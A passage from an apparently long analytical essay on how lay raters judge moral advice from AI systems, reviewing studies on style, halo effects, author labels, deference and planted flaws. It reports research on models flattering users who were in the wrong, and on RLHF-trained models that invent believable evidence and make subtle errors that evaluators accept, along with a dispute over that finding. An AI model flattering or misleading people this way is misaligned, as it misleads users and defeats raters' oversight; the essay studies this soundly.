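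The second experiment by Dillion and colleagues is the most direct comparison of AI advice with an ethicist's. It used 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times. The 900 raters judged the quality of advice from Appiah and GPT-4o without knowing that some of it came from an AI system. According to the published abstract, reprinted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than Appiah's. With hundreds of raters, even a slight difference can be statistically significant.

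The exception was nuance, on which The Decoder reports no significant difference between Appiah and GPT-4o. However, *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, a Scientific American opinion article about the preprint, lists nuance among the qualities on which people rated the models higher. One might expect an ethicist's training to show most in fine distinctions. The tie could mean that GPT-4o matched Appiah on nuance, or that raters missed distinctions only he drew.

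GPT-4o might also have learned from Appiah's own answers to some of the dilemmas. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns fall within the period that the model's training data covers.

### What the researchers concluded

Dillion and colleagues changed their main claim between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint's title says that GPT-4o "outperforms expert ethicist". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* also quotes the preprint as saying that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title says only that the model "rivals" the ethicist in "perceived moral expertise". In the published abstract, they conclude that people may increasingly see language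 models as sources of moral expertise and as complements to human guidance.

The ratings support the published conclusion because it is about what people think. They support the preprint's conclusion only if lay raters recognise moral expertise when they read it.

Howe and colleagues were less consistent. Their title is about perception, but in their discussion they write that ChatGPT "outperformed the professional advice columnists".

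Aharoni and colleagues say that GPT-4 met the standard for passing the comparative Moral Turing Test, but they doubt that current models have moral intelligence. They note that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral offences from breaches of convention, as GPT-4 did. They worry that models may produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk that persuades without regard for the truth, and that people may act on it. The high ratings add to this worry, since people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy may not check its advice.

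### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to treat the average judgment of crowdworkers as more reliable than Appiah's. Marcus argued that Appiah thinks long and earnestly about each answer, and that a rater who reads it quickly might have trouble accepting it, perhaps for legitimate reasons.

This objection limits what the ratings can prove, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice was worse. It also depends on how casually the raters read. It would apply less to a rater who spent several minutes on each dilemma, though she would still have spent far less time than Appiah.

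Marcus also said that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right answer. That makes it harder to say what the raters got wrong, although they could still have missed a consideration that was in Appiah's advice but not in GPT-4o's.

*Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* contains evidence on both sides. It cites research showing that people don't always recognise good advice, and that they tend to follow advisers who seem expert, whether or not they are. But it describes word-search experiments in which players advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. An expert in ethics might likewise give poor advice, although explaining how to find words in a grid is quite different from explaining what someone should do.

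Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor who ran a similar comparison with Appiah's column, conceded part of Marcus's point. He told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. His team, Meincke and colleagues, later wrote that lay raters might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning, and added a panel of ethics scholars and clergy to their study.

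Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, was more confident in the models. He argued that they reason about morality much better than the average human because they have learned from the internet, whereas a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences. His argument gives a reason to expect models to have broad knowledge of moral cases, but it doesn't show that they weigh the considerations well in a particular case. It also doesn't show that they reason better than Appiah, who isn't an average human.

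### Three explanations of the same ratings

The preference for AI advice has at least three possible explanations. The AI advice may have been morally better, and the raters noticed. It may have been about as good morally but better written. Or the raters may have been unable to tell which advice was morally better and chosen on some other basis.

In the second survey by Howe and colleagues, about 73% of workers called ChatGPT's answer better. Even if they meant morally better, that figure doesn't show how often they were right. If ChatGPT's advice was better in every case, 73% of the choices were correct. If the two answers were always equally good, no choice was correct or incorrect, and the 73% reflects something else, such as tone. If the workers chose entirely by tone, 73% would have chosen ChatGPT even if its advice had been worse every time, and only 27% of the choices would have been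 correct.

The model's answers may really have been better, most plausibly in the comparisons with ordinary people. GPT-4 could well be better than most undergraduates at explaining in a few sentences why armed robbery is wrong. The second experiment by Kilov and colleagues also suggests that lay raters respond to more than writing style. If they just liked the way models write, they should have favoured the models again, but they marked several of them down for missing what mattered. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the new scenarios may have changed the style of the models' answers as well as their content.

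Several findings suggest that writing style contributed to raters' preference for AI advice. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's lead in intelligence and rationality was at least twice its lead in virtue, so the passages may have impressed raters more as clever prose than as moral judgment. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and that this could partly explain its higher ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style. The length control by Howe and colleagues doesn't rule out an effect of style, because answers of equal length can differ in warmth and organisation.

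Raters may also have been unable to judge moral quality at all. Participants who favoured GPT-4 on one of the ten questions tended to favour it on the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to related questions correlate, was 0.82). This pattern could come from a single overall impression or from a passage that was better in many ways. The tie on compassion suggests that participants made some distinctions.

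Raters may also prefer a model's advice because it matches their own opinions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes that models can stand in for people in experiments, but it describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. A model that gives the common answer will please most lay raters, even when that answer is wrong.

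In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 153 people judge yes-or-no answers to dilemmas, each with a justification, from human writers and two early OpenAI models. Overall, the judges did not prefer the human answers. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the later of the two models than with the human writers. That model endorsed such sacrifices less often than the human writers did. Because the measure of agreement included the yes-or-no verdict, the judges may have preferred the model because it more often refused to sacrifice someone, regardless of how good its reasons were.

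The right explanation may differ between studies. Real differences in quality probably account for part of GPT-4's lead over undergraduates. GPT-4o's lead over Appiah was slight, and more positive wording might be enough to explain it. Neither Aharoni and colleagues nor Howe and colleagues included pairs of answers where they had independent grounds for calling one better, so we can't tell from their ratings which explanation is right.

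### The age of the models

The three teams tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Garcia and colleagues published in August 2026 but used models from the GPT-3.5 family, and Meincke and colleagues published in March 2026 but used GPT-4. GPT-4o is the newest model whose advice lay raters compared with Appiah's in these studies.

Kilov and colleagues included some later models, up to early 2025, in their comparisons with lay people and philosophers. Newer models did not always get higher ratings. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each had a significant lead over lay writers on two of the five aspects of moral reasoning, while the older GPT-4o led on four.

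## How wording, length, flattery and beliefs about the author affect ratings

When raters score how trustworthy an answer is, they may be influenced not only by the advice but also by how well it is written, whether they believe a thoughtful person wrote it, and whether they feel the writer is on their side. Most comparisons between models and human advisers can't separate these influences, because the texts they used differed in the reasons they gave, their length and their tone all at once.

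### How one impression spreads to every scale

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly on others, such as intelligence and leadership. He called this a halo, and the tendency of one good impression to raise ratings on other scales is now called the halo effect. A rater who admires the writing in the polished answer to Lena may also rate it as thoughtful, moral and trustworthy without checking whether it protects the patient.

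The halo effect reduces how much evidence a long questionnaire provides. Suppose each rater forms one general impression of an answer, and her score on each of seven scales is that impression plus a random error. If graceful prose raises the impression by half a point, it raises all seven scores by half a point. Averaging the scores cancels much of the random error but leaves the half point in place. Extra scales make the average more precise, but not a better measure of moral quality. GPT-4's lead on seven qualities in the study by Aharoni and colleagues could therefore be closer to one finding than to seven.

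Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a language model. Those who found such advisers likeable or intelligent also tended to find them moral, as one would expect from a halo effect. This is only a correlation, and Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a general tendency to rate things favourably could have contributed to it. Because the respondents imagined the exchange, their ratings reflect their attitude to such advisers more than their judgement of any particular piece of advice.

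The halo from good prose can sometimes help raters judge a human writer's reasoning, because people who write clearly may often have thought clearly too. It is less useful with language models, because they can write fluently in support of almost any conclusion.

### Wording and length

Wording could raise ratings because readers may mistake a text that is easy to read for one that is right. Technical vocabulary may suggest that the writer has studied the subject, and a confident tone that she knows the answer. A long answer can cover more considerations, but it can also look thorough while repeating itself.

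*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, by Warren, Nichols and three co-authors, is a published response to Aharoni and colleagues. According to Liew and colleagues, it suggests that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features can make people more likely to see artificial agents as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are properties of a text that affect how people process it, such as how common or abstract its words are. Aharoni and Nahmias published a reply in the same journal. Liew and colleagues cite both the original study and this reply for the view that sophisticated wording and structure may affect how intelligent a model seems, so the two sides may disagree less than the response's title implies.

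The passages in the original study make it hard to tell how much style contributed to the ratings. In GPT-4's answer about the armed robbery, "personal autonomy" is a specialised term, but it also names a reason why robbery is wrong. Analysing these texts alone could show which features accompany high ratings, but not whether those features caused the ratings. Testing that would require rewriting the students' reasons in GPT-4's vocabulary and GPT-4's reasons in the students'. In *AI’s moral musings seem more convincing than humans’*, her account of the study for the British Psychological Society, Reynolds (2024) similarly suggested that future research vary style and structure.

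Garcia and colleagues came closer to changing style alone. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite justifications from the earlier of their two models to look more human, with instructions to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters and make an occasional spelling mistake. Another 77 participants judged the rewritten answers mixed with human ones. In the emotionally difficult dilemmas, where other participants had leaned towards the models, these participants showed no preference. The researchers took this as a sign that linguistic quality probably affects whether people accept a moral judgment.

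The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. The earlier model had no statistically significant lead over the human writers before the rewriting, so there was little for the rewriting to remove. The significant difference came from comparing three sets of answers, including the later model's, which nobody rewrote. Also, cutting a justification to 120 characters, or about 20 words, may remove some of its reasons along with its style.

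The evidence about length is mixed. In their abstract, Garcia and colleagues list length, typing errors and first-person pronouns among the cues that influenced agreement. In their results, all three cues affected participants' guesses about who had written an answer, but only first-person pronouns significantly affected agreement, and only in the rewritten set. Length might have had no clear effect on agreement because longer answers gained approval for seeming more thorough but lost it for seeming more likely to come from a machine. Howe and colleagues controlled for length and found that workers still preferred ChatGPT when its answers were half their original length, which also counts against a simple length effect.

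In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 804 people to imagine being at fault in a quarrel and to read one reply about it. Some replies were warm and human-like, with informal and emotional language, and others were neutral and machine-like. Tone by itself made no significant difference to how good participants thought the reply was, how capable they thought the adviser was or whether they would ask it again. The experiment did not vary polish or vocabulary, the features blamed in the response to Aharoni and colleagues.

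None of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test case about elections, in which a reward model, rather than a person, scored the fluent wrong answer higher. A researcher could easily test whether lay raters reward unjustified confidence in moral advice by adding or removing phrases such as "it depends on what Tom told the doctor" and comparing the ratings. The test would have to distinguish justified from unjustified doubt, because hedging about an unknown fact improves the advice.

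### Beliefs about the author

The same words can seem more or less moral depending on who the reader thinks wrote them. A reader may discount a machine's advice because she thinks a machine can't care about anyone, or trust it more because she thinks it has no agenda of its own.

Participants in the study by Garcia and colleagues knew that some of the answers came from AI. Each participant read about 45 answers, guessed the source of each, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the earlier model's answers were mixed with human ones and 71% of the time with the later model's, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The later model, which was easier to spot, tended to repeat the question pedantically. For example, when asked whether it was appropriate to leave an injured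 man by the road to protect a car's leather seats, it began by explaining that this was "not appropriate".

On average, participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever actually wrote them. In the set containing the later model's answers, however, this difference was not significant for the most emotional dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues attribute the pattern to an anti-AI bias, perhaps a form of loyalty to one's own group. But participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so disagreeing with an answer could also have led them to believe an AI wrote it. Someone who finds a justification cold and wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it.

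The words in the justifications make this second explanation plausible. Garcia and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict participants' responses from individual words. "Lives", "save" and "deaths", which often appear when people weigh costs against benefits, predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. In the rewritten answers, participants also treated cost-benefit language as a sign of AI authorship, although the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several. But the cost-benefit words mostly occur in justifications for sacrificing someone, and "murder" mostly occurs in statements that killing the innocent is wrong, so a participant who disagreed with "it saves five lives" may have been rejecting the sacrifice rather than the wording.

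Researchers can test whether beliefs about the author affect ratings, rather than the reverse, by assigning the author label themselves. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people AI-written replies and told some of them that another person had written the replies. On a seven-point scale, the human label raised perceived quality by 0.64 points and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09. The replies were identical, so their moral quality cannot explain the difference. Meincke and colleagues found a smaller penalty for AI authorship. People preferred AI advice in 47% of dilemmas when they knew its source and in 53.7% when they didn't.

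This bias works against AI, so it can't explain why lay people preferred AI advice in earlier studies. Hardly any participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues suspected that a machine was involved before the researchers mentioned one. If more had, GPT-4's lead would probably have been smaller. The bias should also matter less in training. A rater who compares two answers from a model usually knows that a model wrote both, so any bias against AI applies to both and cancels out.

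### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which in a personal quarrel is usually that they were right. Most people enjoy hearing this, but they also have another reason to rate it highly. Someone who believes she was right will naturally think that an adviser who agrees with her has judged the case well. Her rating then reflects the opinion she already had, so a developer learns nothing new from it about who was right.

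Cheng and colleagues first measured how often models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing only posts where the community had voted that they did. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases on average. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

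The two experiments with imagined quarrels used four cases in which Reddit voters had condemned the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants didn't know how the community had voted. They imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In a third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how many points each change added on seven-point scales. "Moral trust" means belief in the adviser's integrity.

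| What changed | Perceived quality | Moral trust | Willingness to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply took the user's side (imagined quarrel, tone also varied) | +0.64 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Reply took the user's side (imagined quarrel, author label also varied) | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Model took the user's side (participant's own conflict) | +0.46 | +0.45 | +0.61 |
| Label named a human author instead of AI (imagined quarrel) | +0.64 | +1.09 | +0.67 |

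All of these effects were statistically significant. Taking the user's side raised perceived quality by roughly 9–15%. The gain in moral trust looks like a halo effect. Because the researchers controlled which reply each participant saw, we know that being told they were right made people think better of the adviser's character. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

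For the imagined quarrels, there is also independent reason to think that the higher-rated reply was worse, because it contradicted outsiders' judgment that the poster was in the wrong. Those outsiders were Reddit users, who may have unusual standards, but Cheng and colleagues report that their comparison of models with people held up when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead. There is no such outside judgment for the real conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case the agreeable model gave them the correct answer.

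The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because every reply either approved or disapproved. Participants may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding praise. A neutral reply would have helped to separate the two, but Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

### Users and hired raters

A hired rater who reads about somebody else's quarrel has less reason to reward flattery than the person who had the quarrel. If Tom asked an AI system whether he could keep quiet about the double dose, he could lose his job, but a stranger paid to compare the replies would lose nothing if the better one told Tom to confess. The Reddit voters were also outsiders, and they condemned posters whom the models excused. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings from people who were, or imagined being, a party to the dispute. None of the three experiments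 asked outsiders to rate the same replies, so the ratings don't show that outsiders reward flattery too.

Still, a developer's instructions can lead an outside rater to judge somewhat as a user would. The participants in the imagined quarrels had never met the other person and had nothing to lose, yet putting themselves in the poster's place made them favour the reply that excused them. OpenAI gave its raters a similar instruction in 2022, telling them to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. A rater who follows it in Tom's case will think about how it would feel to be told to confess, and may forget about the patient.

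Some raters judge replies to their own messages. Anthropic's workers wrote their own side of each conversation before choosing between the model's replies, so a worker who brought up a dispute with his sister was judging advice about himself. People who vote between two answers in a chat product do the same. These votes may be useful for many purposes, such as finding out which explanation of a tax form is clearer, but in a personal conflict they give only one party's view.

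An experiment could measure how much a rater's role affects their preferences. Researchers would show the same two replies to three groups and ask one to imagine being the person who wrote in, another to imagine being the other party to the dispute, and the third to judge as outsiders. If only the first group preferred the flattering reply, developers could solve much of the problem by changing the instructions and keeping votes on personal disputes out of the training data. Those changes would help less if the outsiders also preferred it, perhaps because people generally like kind and forgiving answers.

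### When good writing is part of good advice

A defender of lay ratings can reply that clear and tactful writing is part of good advice. Lena can't follow advice she doesn't understand, and she may stop reading if the first line makes her feel like a bad friend. Tact can also be morally good in itself, since it shows concern for a person in distress. On this view, raters are right to give extra points for warmth.

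This reply is convincing when two answers give the same verdict for the same reasons, because a rater who prefers the clearer one has made no mistake. It is less convincing when good wording makes up for bad advice. A study could separate the two cases by writing Lena's answer in four versions, with each verdict worded once barely and once warmly. Suppose the study produced the following invented average ratings for "morally good advice" on a seven-point scale.

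| | Tell the doctor | Accept Tom's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bare wording | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Warm wording | 5.6 | 5.0 |

These raters can tell the better advice from the worse when the wording is equally warm or equally bare. They also value warmth, which the defender can accept. But they rate the warm advice to keep quiet (5.0) above the bare advice to tell the doctor (4.8), and the defender can justify this only by claiming that kindness to Lena matters more than the danger to the patient. Warmth also adds more to the bad advice's rating (1.1 points) than to the good advice's (0.8). This may be because it distracts raters from the fault, but a difference this small could have other causes.

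Asking raters a factual question, such as whether the reply deals with the patient's remaining risk of bleeding, would show more directly whether the wording had misled them. A kind opening sentence doesn't change the correct answer, so if raters say yes more often after reading the warm version of the bad advice, the wording has affected what they noticed and not just what they valued. Neither Aharoni and colleagues nor Howe and colleagues asked such a question.

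If the defence of tact is right, and people value tactful advice partly because it helps them do the right thing, the replies they rate higher should lead them to act better. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a reply that didn't take their side, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic reply, which participants rated more highly. A warm tone had no significant effect on people's willingness to make amends, so at least in these quarrels, an adviser could have told people kindly that they were wrong without making them less willing to put things right.

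## Whether lay readers can tell good moral reasons from bad ones

A rater who likes warm wording may still notice a bad argument. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) varied the reasons given for advice about everyday dilemmas and tested how people responded.

They were mainly interested in how a language model changes people's moral views. A reader may see for herself that the model's reasons are good, or she may adopt its view because the model recommends it, which philosophers call moral deference. Landes and colleagues object to deference because it can hold back people's moral growth and understanding. Deference is also a problem in a rater, because developers want her judgment as a check on the model, and if she defers to the answer she is rating, her rating only repeats the model's view.

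### Changing the verdict and the adviser

In the first study, 189 people in the UK considered six dilemmas, each between a selfish and an altruistic option. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each option in each dilemma. Some participants were told the advice came from ChatGPT, and others were told it came from Frederick Shields, an invented adviser with a PhD in philosophy. They then used a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) to mark what should be done.

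People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Whether the adviser was named as a philosopher or as ChatGPT made no significant difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

Participants also rated how good the advice was on a 100-point scale. The altruistic advice averaged 78.9 and the selfish advice 39.2. The same model had written both at the same length, so the ratings probably reflect what the advice said more than how it was written. But a gap this wide could arise just because people give high ratings to verdicts they already agree with, whatever reasons the advice gives.

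In the second study, 490 people tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave half of them useful answers to their questions and the other half useless ones, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first group rated its advice at 38.0 and the second at −33.4. Despite this difference, both groups changed their judgments by similar amounts after reading the same sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a used car.

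Landes and colleagues could therefore rule out one kind of deference, following an adviser because of its good record, but they couldn't yet tell whether participants had judged the reasons or followed any advice that looked reasonable.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons. Participants first gave their own view of a dilemma and had some useful exchanges with AdviceAI on other matters. AdviceAI then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways.

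One group read the selfish advice from the first study, which counted as having good reasons. Those reasons were that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably see the sale "as a smart financial move". Another group read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length. The last group read absurd reasons, including that laptops "might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200" and that fortune-telling squirrels predicted fame for the seller.

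| Reasons for the selfish option | Average change in judgment | Ratings of AdviceAI's quality and trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Good | about 10 points more selfish | Highest |
| None | 6.9 points more selfish | Middle |
| Absurd | 6.9 points more altruistic | Lowest |

The figure of 10 is inferred from the first two groups' combined average of 8.4. The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that participants were deferring. They say people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then follow it, unless something in it is obviously wrong.

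This conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, about 9 points on this scale, so the study may have missed a smaller effect of good reasons. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading any advice, and some people may have changed their answers simply because they had thought about the dilemma again.

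The result for absurd reasons needs even more caution, because Landes and colleagues had not predicted that bad reasons would push people the other way. They ask readers to treat this "backfire effect" carefully until others have tested it. They suggest that people take bad reasons as a sign that the AI is unreliable in that case. The squirrels may instead have made the selfish option itself look ridiculous, but under either explanation participants noticed that something was wrong.

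### Rating advice and taking it

Good reasons raised the ratings but didn't change people's minds any further. Participants rated AdviceAI's quality and trustworthiness highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none and lowest when its reasons were absurd. Their willingness to follow its advice in future followed the same pattern. The paper's tests of these ratings compare all three groups at once, so the difference between good reasons and none may be less certain than the overall pattern.

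Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, but that doesn't show that lay ratings are worthless. Developers train models on ratings, not on whether raters change their minds. A person can recognise that one answer is better argued than another without changing her own opinion. She can also follow advice that she would rate poorly, as many people in the first two studies seem to have done.

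The study also suggests that developers who want to know about the reasons in an answer will probably learn more by asking raters about them directly. The type of reasons accounted for about 28% of the variation in how strongly participants agreed that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation with good reasons, but only 9% in their ratings of AdviceAI's quality. This may be partly because the quality question was about AdviceAI in general, which had just been helpful on other matters.

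However, putting the three versions in order took little skill. A participant only had to notice whether the advice gave any reasons and whether they were absurd. She didn't have to notice a gap in a reasonable-sounding argument, although the "good" reasons had one. Like the polished answer to Lena, they leave out what matters most, which here is that the seller had given his word. They also rest on an unsupported assumption that the uncle won't mind. Landes and colleagues themselves call these reasons only "prima facie" good, meaning good at first sight.

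The low mark for selfish advice in the first study suggests that many people saw something wrong with it, but nobody asked them what. Some may have spotted the missing promise, while others may just have disliked the conclusion. Raters in the second group would also mark down a well-argued answer if they disliked its conclusion.

If raters use a "good enough" test, they can weed out very poor answers but will struggle to rank the rest. Most answers from a current model would pass, so a rater choosing between two passing answers needs some other basis, such as tone. Deference should be less of a problem when raters compare two answers than when they score one, because a rater can't defer to both answers if one tells Lena to speak up and the other tells her to keep quiet.

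Wolff's dissertation reports four studies of moral advice from AI and human advisers. It found a closer link between rating advice and taking it, with people who found the advice helpful more likely to revise their earlier decisions. But this is a correlation, and people may call advice helpful because they have already decided to follow it. Landes and colleagues avoided that problem by controlling which reasons each participant saw.

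### Arguments for and against the same sacrifice

When two pieces of advice about the same case contradict each other, at most one can have the right verdict, unless both options are acceptable. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used such contradictory advice in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each.

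Each participant then read one of ChatGPT's answers before judging a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version they could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, and in the other they could push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. The analysis covered the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's view. It made little difference whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or a human moral adviser.

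ChatGPT's opposing answers could each sway readers, so readers were not reliably picking out the side with the better case. This doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because philosophers have serious arguments on both sides of these dilemmas, and someone who had never thought about them could reasonably give weight to the first argument she read. Krügel and colleagues also measured people's views of the sacrifice, not their ratings of the advice, so the experiment tests how advice affects people.

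In the study, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet when they said what they would have thought without it, their answers still leaned towards the side they had read. Researchers who want to check raters against their own opinions should therefore ask for those opinions before the raters read an answer, because reading it may influence what they report.

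The same three researchers returned to the subject in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants read what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT's advice on a single dilemma about sacrificing someone. Some versions gave only a recommendation, and others added a short justification. People did not accept the advice more readily when it came with reasons, whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. The agreement with Landes and colleagues is useful because the two teams used different dilemmas and designs.

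*Justification optional* suggests that advice may offer people an easy escape from a moral dilemma. Someone who wants to avoid a hard choice needs a recommendation more than an argument. This motive should affect hired raters less because they have no such choice to make, although the study's participants faced only an imaginary dilemma themselves.

### Plausible answers that are wrong

Absurd arguments are easy to reject, but raters have more trouble with an answer that is well written and wrong. Researchers can study this problem more easily in subjects where they can check the answers, which they can't do in ethics.

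Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge models' work on reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on test cases they wrote. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with the known answers, for models before and after training with RLHF or a close substitute.

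The evaluators were better qualified for these tasks than most lay raters are for moral advice. The 35 readers, recruited through Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They earned more for correct decisions. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer (the false-positive rate).

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
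|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Score from a model of people's judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Score from a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first reading setup, evaluators misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

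Wen and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answers convinced people. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one often invented something irrelevant, or began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model kept to one line of argument, invented more believable quotations and statistics, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar change. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluators' top rating, but in one set of tests the model also made more unverified claims and did more "paltering" (misleading people with true statements).

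### A dispute about the training

Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found that during training the model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. In about 86–88% of the examples, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded right.

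Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the setup based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. The programming inputs were also cut, but less severely, and the researchers would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect there.

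Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters don't have time to check long sources either. The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model it trained. A hurried rater may well skip the source, but a developer has little reason to train a model on questions the model can't answer.

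The dispute is about how often training produces misleading answers, so the original human results still bear on whether raters notice such answers. Evaluators who had the full passage accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so these results come from one experiment with few evaluators and two small models that are now several generations old.

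### From reading comprehension to ethics

The tricks that fooled the readers could also appear in moral advice. An answer to Lena could include an invented hospital policy that lets nurses settle small mistakes among themselves, or a consistent argument based on the false premise that the danger has passed. Lay raters have no obvious advantage in spotting a false claim about blood thinners, and the moral conclusion can depend on such a claim.

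The error rates themselves don't carry over to cases like Lena's. The evaluators had three minutes with a passage of 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so they couldn't check everything. Lena's message is one paragraph, so a rater can keep all of it in mind and see that the polished answer ignores the patient. The rater has also dealt with promises, loyalty and blame all her life, which might help her notice a bad excuse even if she would miss a bad inference about a story she hadn't read.

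This familiarity could also make readers worse at judging arguments. People often have a moral opinion before they start reading, and they may check an argument less carefully if it supports that opinion. A comprehension question gives them little reason to want one answer to be right. The results of Wen and colleagues show that skilled people who are trying to be accurate can still accept plausible errors, but they can't show whether familiarity helps more than it hurts.

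### An experiment with planted flaws

None of these experiments asked lay people to compare sound moral advice with equally well-written advice that had a known flaw. To test this, researchers could start with cases like Lena's, where nearly everyone who reads a bare description agrees on the verdict. They could then write several answers to each case, matched for length and tone, and plant a different flaw in each.

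| Version | Advice and main reason | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Tell the doctor, because the patient may still bleed | None |
| False premise | Accept Tom's promise, because a single extra dose wears off within minutes | The factual claim is untrue |
| Omission | Accept Tom's promise, because his family depends on his job | The patient is missing |
| Bad weighing | Accept Tom's promise, because he is sure to lose his job and a bleed is only possible | A grave risk counts for nothing because it is uncertain |
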